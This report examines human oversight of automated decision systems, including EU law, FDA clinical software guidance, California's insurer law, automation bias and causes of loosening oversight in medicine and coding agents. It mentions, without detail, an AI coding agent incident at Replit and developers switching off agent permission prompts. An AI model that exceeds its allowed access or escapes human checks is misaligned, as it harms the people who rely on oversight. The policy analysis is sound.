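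In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An earlier step can therefore fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even when a person makes the final decision.

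Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the vast majority of AI systems will fall outside the GDPR's protection because a person takes part. They are probably right about many systems, but they don't account for the requirement that the person's involvement be real. They do mention that the UK's data protection regulator insists on "meaningful" human input, and complain that companies and researchers rarely explain how to achieve it.

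An applicant loses the Article 22 right to contest a refusal if a competent clerk properly reviewed the application, even though the software may have misled the clerk. The law treats meaningful review as a substitute for the right to challenge the result. Experts often accept a machine's wrong advice, so people may need both.

### When reviewable software is not a medical device

US law takes a different approach to clinical software. Instead of requiring oversight, it exempts some software from regulation if a clinician can exercise it. The Cures Act removed certain decision-support programs from the legal definition of a medical device, which means that the FDA does not regulate them as such. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

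1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

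Every mammography and X-ray model fails the first condition, however well its output is explained. A program that suggests antibiotics from a patient's symptoms and history can meet the conditions, but only if the doctor can evaluate the reasons for the suggestion. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the conditions, but it is guidance, so a company can use another method if it satisfies the law.

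To allow independent review, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended patients, the information the software needs, how it reaches its recommendations, the data behind the software and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show which facts about the patient are missing or unexpected. The agency warns against information overload and wants the most relevant details first.

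A company could supply all of this and still have doctors who accept the software's recommendations without reviewing them, because the condition depends on whether the software is intended to enable a review, not on whether doctors carry one out. The FDA comes closest to requiring proof when it notes that some developers may need usability testing, in which typical users try the product, to show that they meet the condition.

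### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance, and it reissued the new version on 29 January. The main changes concern programs that offer a single recommendation and those that support urgent decisions.

In 2022 the FDA interpreted the word "recommendations" in the law to mean a list of options, so a program that gave one specific answer counted as a medical device. Mondaq's *Developers Take Note* explains that the FDA linked this interpretation to automation bias, which it thought a single answer might encourage. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that, in practice, developers seemed to need a list even when only one option made medical sense.

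The FDA has kept its interpretation of the law but will not enforce it against a program that offers one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Such a program may now recommend a single antibiotic, for example. The change is sensible, because adding bad options to a list would have done little to make a doctor think harder. But Covington notes that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate". The developer has to decide that only one choice is reasonable before the doctor sees the case, which is part of the judgment that the doctor's review was supposed to check.

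On urgent decisions, the change is mostly one of reasoning. The 2022 guidance treated software for urgent decisions as failing the condition about recommendations. The new version treats it as failing the condition about independent review, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the advice. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation, give pairs of examples:

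| Can avoid regulation as a device | Remains a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble | Predicts the risk over the next 24 hours |
| Suggests a treatment route for chronic back pain | Suggests one for back pain after an accident |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery from near-live measurements, to guide immediate care |

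An alarm for sepsis also remains a device, a description that fits what the Epic and Johns Hopkins systems do.

The new reasoning is better because it rests on what a person can do in the time available. It also fits the Uber crash, where the driver could not have relied on the car's alarm to prevent the collision. But the FDA cites only a 2004 conference paper by Mary Cummings to support its claim that urgency increases automation bias, and it has not defined how urgent is too urgent. Doctors without time pressure also accept wrong advice, as the experiments with mammograms and written cases showed, so having time to review advice does not guarantee that a doctor will review it well.

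The guidance barely mentions AI. Covington points out that the guidance doesn't explain how the conditions apply to medical chatbots for clinicians or to AI-generated prescription renewals, which Utah is already testing. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exemption because its user is not a health professional.

### California's rule for insurers

California's SB 1120, which its sponsor called the Physicians Make Decisions Act, comes closer to requiring a human in the loop. It covers how health insurers decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024, and it took effect in January 2025, according to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

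California's law lets health insurers use AI tools in this process, but a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make the decision (Tobey, Birrane and Kopans, 2024, *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*).

California's SB 1120 bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care based "in whole or in part" on medical necessity, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024). The professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. *Healthcare AI 2025* (Brown and Grimm, 2025) describes the law as banning refusals based "solely" on AI, which makes it sound like Article 22 of the GDPR, but the law's wording is stricter. An insurer would struggle to comply if its doctors signed refusals in batches, as Cigna's reportedly did.

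The law also bars an insurer's software from basing its determination only on data about groups of patients, and it requires the insurer to review the software's performance periodically. These rules are relevant to complaints like the one against nH Predict.

An insurer could still satisfy much of California's SB 1120 on paper without its doctors exercising judgment. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) notes that state law already gave licensed professionals the power to approve or refuse requests for care, so their sign-off was not new. SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many cases one doctor can decide in a day, so an inspector would need the insurer's own records to tell whether the doctors were exercising judgment. Medicare's WISeR pilot also reserves refusals for clinicians and has the same weakness.

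### Green's objection

Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they have two faults. First, the policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people often can't. Second, they make it easier for governments to adopt bad systems, because officials can answer criticism by pointing to the human who checks the output. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame instead of the people who bought the system. Green writes that these policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" (quoted in Wilson and colleagues).

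The argument holds even if oversight sometimes works. Suppose a welfare agency would reject a fraud detector that wrongly accuses one person in ten, but accepts it once someone promises that staff will review each accusation. If the staff catch only a fifth of the wrong accusations, the agency will still accuse eight innocent people in every 100 it screens. Without the promise of review, the agency would not have bought the system, and none of those eight would have been accused.

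Wilson and colleagues extend this criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". They call its loose use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their environmental efforts. The phrase came from control engineering, where a person receives information from a machine and sends instructions back to it. In a loan decision, the person usually has no way to send instructions back, so Wilson and colleagues argue that the phrase reassures people without describing what the human does. They also say that a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, encouraged companies to claim that a human played a role in their systems, because it would have excluded such systems.

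They advise readers who meet the phrase to ask what effect the person has and what evidence supports the claim. This is good advice, but the paper is an argument and does not measure how common humanwashing is. The vagueness also comes more from how people use the phrase than from the phrase itself. Baum and Laux's test, whether the process can finish without the person, gives it a definite meaning but doesn't show whether the person does the job well.

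The paper overreaches when it infers that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. It relies on Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people tend to worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them, but that finding compares the human-AI pair with the AI working alone. A hospital that buys a better model could still get better results than before, even if the model would do better still by itself.

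### Requiring proof

As *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises Green's proposal, an institution would have to justify and evaluate the system it wants to use, then submit it for democratic review and approval. The justification would include evidence that people can perform the oversight the system relies on, so Green would not simply remove the human. Legislators can therefore answer his objection by requiring proof that oversight works instead of assuming it.

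Researchers already know how to produce some of that proof. A regulator could require a vendor to recruit typical users, give them a realistic workload and plant 100 errors among the outputs. If the users caught 60, their true detection rate would probably be between about 50% and 70%. The vendor would also have to report how many correct outputs the users wrongly changed. If that was 1%, their review would reduce the total number of errors only when the machine was wrong more than about 1.6% of the time.

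Article 14 offers a basis for such a requirement, because the provider must make it possible for people to oversee the system "effectively". But it sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer should catch. The missing standards could set one, or they could require only a check that the system has a manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button. Spain's AI agency has already published a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14 to help organisations prepare.

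A test before launch would not be enough. Volunteers who know that researchers are watching may be more careful than a tired radiologist at the end of the week, and reviewers can become less attentive after months of accurate outputs. Deployers would have to repeat the test on their own staff, which a large hospital could manage more easily than a small one.

Some oversight is worth having even if it catches few errors. A person who has lost a benefit may reasonably want to explain her case to someone who can reverse the decision, and an accuracy figure does not measure the value of that. Green's criticism is strongest where a government or company uses human review to justify buying a system that would otherwise be too dangerous. In those cases, if the oversight fails a test, the buyer should have to redesign it, limit what the system does or stop using the system.

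## What drove the changes

Green argues that institutions keep relying on human checks that studies have shown to be weak. If he is right, evidence about how well these checks work has done little to shape oversight, and other causes must have mattered more. Each possible cause implies different times and places for oversight to loosen or tighten.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Better models | Oversight loosens soon after a better model appears, wherever people use it |
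| More output than people can check | Oversight loosens where output grows faster than the number of reviewers |
| Cost and staff shortages | Oversight loosens first where reviewers are scarcest or most expensive |
| Evidence that checking fails | Institutions drop or redesign a check after studies find that it doesn't work |
| Incidents | Oversight tightens soon after an accident, mainly where it happened |
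| Law and liability | Oversight changes when the rules do, and differs between places with different rules |
| Public trust | Oversight loosens once people feel more comfortable with the machine |

Nobody has tested these causes by experiment, and several usually act at once. The best evidence comes from pairs of similar cases that differ in one cause.

### Better models

Better models made some of the looser arrangements possible. No amount of trust would have let the coding tools of 2021 rewrite Bun.

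If capability were the only cause, though, oversight would loosen mainly when new models came out. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, Claude Code's longest stretches of unattended work instead grew steadily, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, with no obvious jumps at model releases. The model stayed the same between releases, so something else was probably lengthening the runs. Users may have come to trust the agent, given it bigger tasks or learned to write instructions that needed fewer corrections.

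The argument has gaps, because people switch to a new model over days or weeks, which would make a sudden change look gradual, and Anthropic also improves the software around the model between releases. The figures also cover only the longest turns, about one in a thousand. They are evidence against capability being the sole cause, but it could still be the largest one.

Medicine provides better evidence against the idea that accuracy drove the changes. The eye-screening software IDx-DR has issued results without a doctor since 2018, although it misses about one in eight patients with the disease it looks for. The AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues scored slightly higher alone than the physicians who used it, yet physicians still make that kind of diagnosis. Scores on different tasks aren't strictly comparable, but accuracy alone can hardly explain why the eye software was the first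 to work without a doctor.

### More code than people can read

Developers now produce much more code than their colleagues can easily check. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers in 2025 and found that AI use was associated with faster delivery but less stable releases. Google sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to invent the finding about stability.

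An essay published by O'Reilly cites an analysis by CircleCI, which sells a service for building and testing software. Across 28 million automated runs, activity rose by 59%, but the typical team's activity on its main code, which goes into the finished product, fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years.

The most dramatic figures also come from a vendor. Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) draws on records from 22,000 developers at companies that use the vendor's measurement software. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

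| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
|---|---|
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. Faros AI also reports that each developer merged 16.2% more pull requests. In a team of constant size, 57.9% more incidents spread over 16.2% more pull requests would mean about 36% more incidents per pull request, not 243%. The measures may come from different sets of teams, but the claim that the rate tripled is still unreliable. The company also gives no starting rate for unreviewed merges, so a 31.3% rise could be from 3% to 4% or from 30% to 39%. Most teams used more AI as time went on, so anything else that changed over those two years could have contributed to the increases.

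Unreviewed merges rose with volume at these companies, as expected if overload loosens oversight. But in the open-source projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the share of agents' merged work without human review fell sharply as agents spread. One possible reason is that volunteers with too much to read can turn contributions away, unlike employees with deadlines.

The case is stronger that overload has led to the use of AI reviewers. In the vendor's data, the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from none to a quarter. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support for this explanation, based on interviews with 18 senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence. Those in business software consistently said the work of validating AI output was growing faster than people's capacity to do it.

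### Too few radiologists

Radiology had too few people to read scans before AI added to anyone's workload. The UK is short of more than 2,300 full-time consultant radiologists, or 32% of the number it needs, and *UK radiology workforce gap widens* reports a forecast that the shortfall will reach 40% by 2030. In 2024 the workforce grew by 4.7% and demand for CT and MRI scans by 8%, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology 2024 Workforce Census*. Demand for these scans therefore rose by about 3% per radiologist.

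Part of the problem is money. AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR releases latest data on workforce* reports that 36% of UK radiology departments had a freeze on hiring radiologists in 2025, up from 19% the year before. The health service spent a record £362 million on short-term cover, two thirds of which went to private companies that read scans remotely, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years*. Nearly a million results in England still took more than a month.

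Those delays occur because a hospital normally can't send out a result until a radiologist has signed it. When the hospital is overloaded, scans wait or go to a radiologist elsewhere. An overloaded software team can merge a change that nobody has read, unless its own rules prevent it. Overload creates pressure in both places, but it loosens oversight only where work can proceed without review.

Radiologist shortages are also a poor guide to which countries will adopt AI first. The UK has 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people and Denmark has 15.8, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows*. Yet some Danish screening programmes already use AI in reading mammograms, while England is still running a trial. A shortage clearly isn't enough by itself to make a country adopt AI. It may well have driven the Danish programmes, though, because a national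 headcount can hide a local lack of breast specialists.

The US also has a shortage of radiologists, though Radiology Business' *Best of the Week* (2026) describes a report that found it smaller and more local than people believed, with about 1,470 openings unfilled for two months or more. Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction* reports a projection that the supply of radiologists will grow by nearly 26% over 30 years and the use of imaging by 17% to 27%, which would leave the shortage roughly unchanged. American clinics can't save a second reading as Sweden did, because usually only one radiologist reads a US mammogram.

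Scarcity explains most where the alternative is no check at all, as with IDx-DR and with Utah's patients who have no regular doctor.

In software, the main burden of oversight is the time it takes developers. Many Claude Code users had switched off its permission prompts before Anthropic changed the default, which is good evidence that they wanted fewer interruptions, whatever the company's motives. But people can misjudge how much time AI saves them. The O'Reilly essay describes an early 2025 experiment by METR, an independent research organisation, in which open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been about 20% faster. The tools have improved since then, but a company that trusts such impressions might still relax its checks to protect time savings it doesn't have.

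### Evidence that checking fails

Payment explains the spread of the first mammography software much better than evidence does, which counts against the view that evidence drives oversight. Lehman and colleagues recount that the software spread quickly after Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2002. By 2008, US radiologists were using it on about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, even though a large 2007 study had found that it led to more false alarms and detected hardly any more cancers.

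Lawmakers in California and the EU have also written new duties that depend on a person noticing a machine's mistakes, despite a growing body of research on automation bias.

Evidence seems to matter when an institution needs permission to change or needs to defend the change politically. England began its mammography trial after Swedish and other studies gave good results, and California's regulator dropped disengagement reports because they were uninformative.

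Anthropic says it built auto mode because of approval fatigue, and its experiment with professional testers supports this. But the company also has a commercial interest in longer runs, and it is unclear from its statements which reason mattered more. Even if users had read every prompt carefully, Anthropic might have built auto mode because they found the prompts annoying.

### Accidents

Accidents have mostly led to more human oversight. After the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber put a second person back in its test cars. The link between the crash and this change is among the best supported in the record, because before it resumed testing the company changed several of the things that investigators criticised.

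Developers usually respond to a failure with narrower measures than a return to checking everything. An engineer who worked on underwater vehicles for energy companies told Bosch and colleagues about a team that extended a vehicle's autonomy without repeating its controlled tests. During a trial, the $5 million machine went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its own emergency stop. The engineer concluded that the team should not have skipped the tests, but he still expected such vehicles to become more autonomous. After the Lemkin incident, Replit promised to separate its databases, which would limit the agent's access without requiring a person to approve each command.

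The evidence for other links between accidents and rules is mainly timing. California gained new powers over driverless cars two and a half years after the Cruise accident, and it had many other reasons to revise its rules in that time. Amazon's supposed rule on senior approval is even weaker evidence, because Amazon denies that the rule exists.

Accidents don't seem to change the general direction either. Uber's crash led to tighter oversight at the company, but other companies went on to run thousands of cars without a human driver.

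### Law and liability

The sharpest contrasts in oversight come from law. Vara's European certificate lets its software report normal mammograms in 32 countries, but Germany's screening programme still requires two radiologists. The software is the same on both sides of the border, so its accuracy can't explain the difference. Doctronic's AI could presumably ask the same questions in Nevada as in Utah, but it renews prescriptions in Utah because Utah waived its rules.

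These comparisons are strong evidence that law determines where and when oversight changes in medicine, but they don't explain why governments change their rules. Utah's officials acted partly because they thought too many people went without their medicine, so a shortage of care may be an underlying cause of the legal change. The EU's AI Act can't have caused much change yet, because lawmakers postponed its main oversight duties.

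Law also can't explain most of the changes in software oversight. Few rules specify who must read a company's code, and companies loosened and tightened their review practices within months.

Liability is harder to separate from law in general. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,692 doctors what would help them adopt AI. The top answers were evidence that it is safe and effective, which 88% called important, and assurances about data privacy (86%). Clear liability rules ranked lower. Doctors may understate how much they worry about lawsuits, but the survey gives no reason to think liability matters more to them than safety does.

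### What patients want

Growing trust among patients does not appear to have loosened oversight in medicine, since most surveys show their comfort with AI falling or unchanged. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center polled 3,488 US adults, and 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment, the same share as in December 2022, according to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026). The share who said they would be comfortable fell from 39% to 30%, though more people said they were unsure in 2026. Among adults under 30, the share who expect AI to make patients' outcomes worse rose from 29% to 45% over the same period.

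Pain News Network's *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare* reports a similar decline in an Ohio State University survey, in which the share of respondents open to AI in their own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026.

A Gallup poll from November 2026 looks like an exception. Over half of US adults said they would be comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment if a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). Doctors were less comfortable than patients (Thompson, 2026, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*).

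The two polls probably differ because they asked different questions. Pew asked about a provider who relies on AI, while Gallup's question included a clinician who could overrule it. But a clinician who can review a decision may not have done so. Utah's practice of checking prescriptions after they go out could arguably meet Gallup's condition, but many who said yes may have imagined something closer to a doctor reading each case.

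Public opinion also varies with the task, and practice does not follow it closely. Pew found that 52% would accept AI translation of health information if a person reviewed it, and another 26% would accept it without review. For insurance decisions, 46% wanted no AI at all and only 5% would let it decide alone, yet insurers have still used software in these decisions for years. Public distrust may have helped California pass its law on insurers, though this is inferred from the timing.

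### Mistakes that people can undo

Many of these causes change oversight in the same way, so their effects are easier to separate within a single product, where most of them stay constant. Claude Code's auto mode checks most shell commands but not edits to project files, which developers can undo. The model, the user and the burden of an interruption are the same in both cases. Nolla's limits are similar, since a patient can stop using an acne cream, but some harm from isotretinoin tablets would be permanent.

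The ability to undo a mistake is only part of the story, since someone first has to notice it.

| Work | Can people undo a mistake? | When does it usually appear? | Oversight in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing files in a project | Yes, with version control | Minutes to weeks | The agent edits freely, and people or tools often review the result |
| Cooling a data centre | Mostly, by changing the settings | Minutes | The software acts within limits, and operators can take over |
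| Prescribing acne cream | Usually, by stopping treatment | Days | Doctors check afterwards, once the first 100 patients are through |
| Reading a screening mammogram | Not the lost time if a cancer grows | Months to years | At least one radiologist reads every image under the MASAI rule |

A manager of airline crew-planning software told Bosch and colleagues that he found AI most valuable in recovering from disruptions, where results come back within seconds, and least valuable in planning a month's work. People can learn when to trust a machine if they find out quickly that it was wrong.

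Mammography complicates this, because Swedish programmes have reduced the second reading even though a missed cancer may take years to appear. Slow feedback seems to have delayed the change but not prevented it. MASAI took almost five years to report its full count of missed cancers, while Sumner's compiler and tests found most of his agents' errors within days. When mistakes surface slowly, a trial has to gather the evidence about errors that a developer gets quickly, and programmes short of readers may not wait for it to finish.

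If this is right, oversight should loosen further as people gather experience, and engineers expect it to. Bosch and colleagues interviewed practitioners in March and April 2026. Nearly all described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected to move to a human on the loop. The underwater-vehicle engineer said people should always be in the loop at the start, and that companies could "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. Some interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, and forecasts by people who build these systems are weak evidence of what will happen. But the interviews do show that these practitioners see experience with a system, more than a better model, as the reason to give it more freedom.

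One of them, an architect of defence surveillance systems, disagreed about his own field. He said that his country's law, not the technology, keeps a person responsible for lethal decisions, and he expected the law to change quickly in a war.
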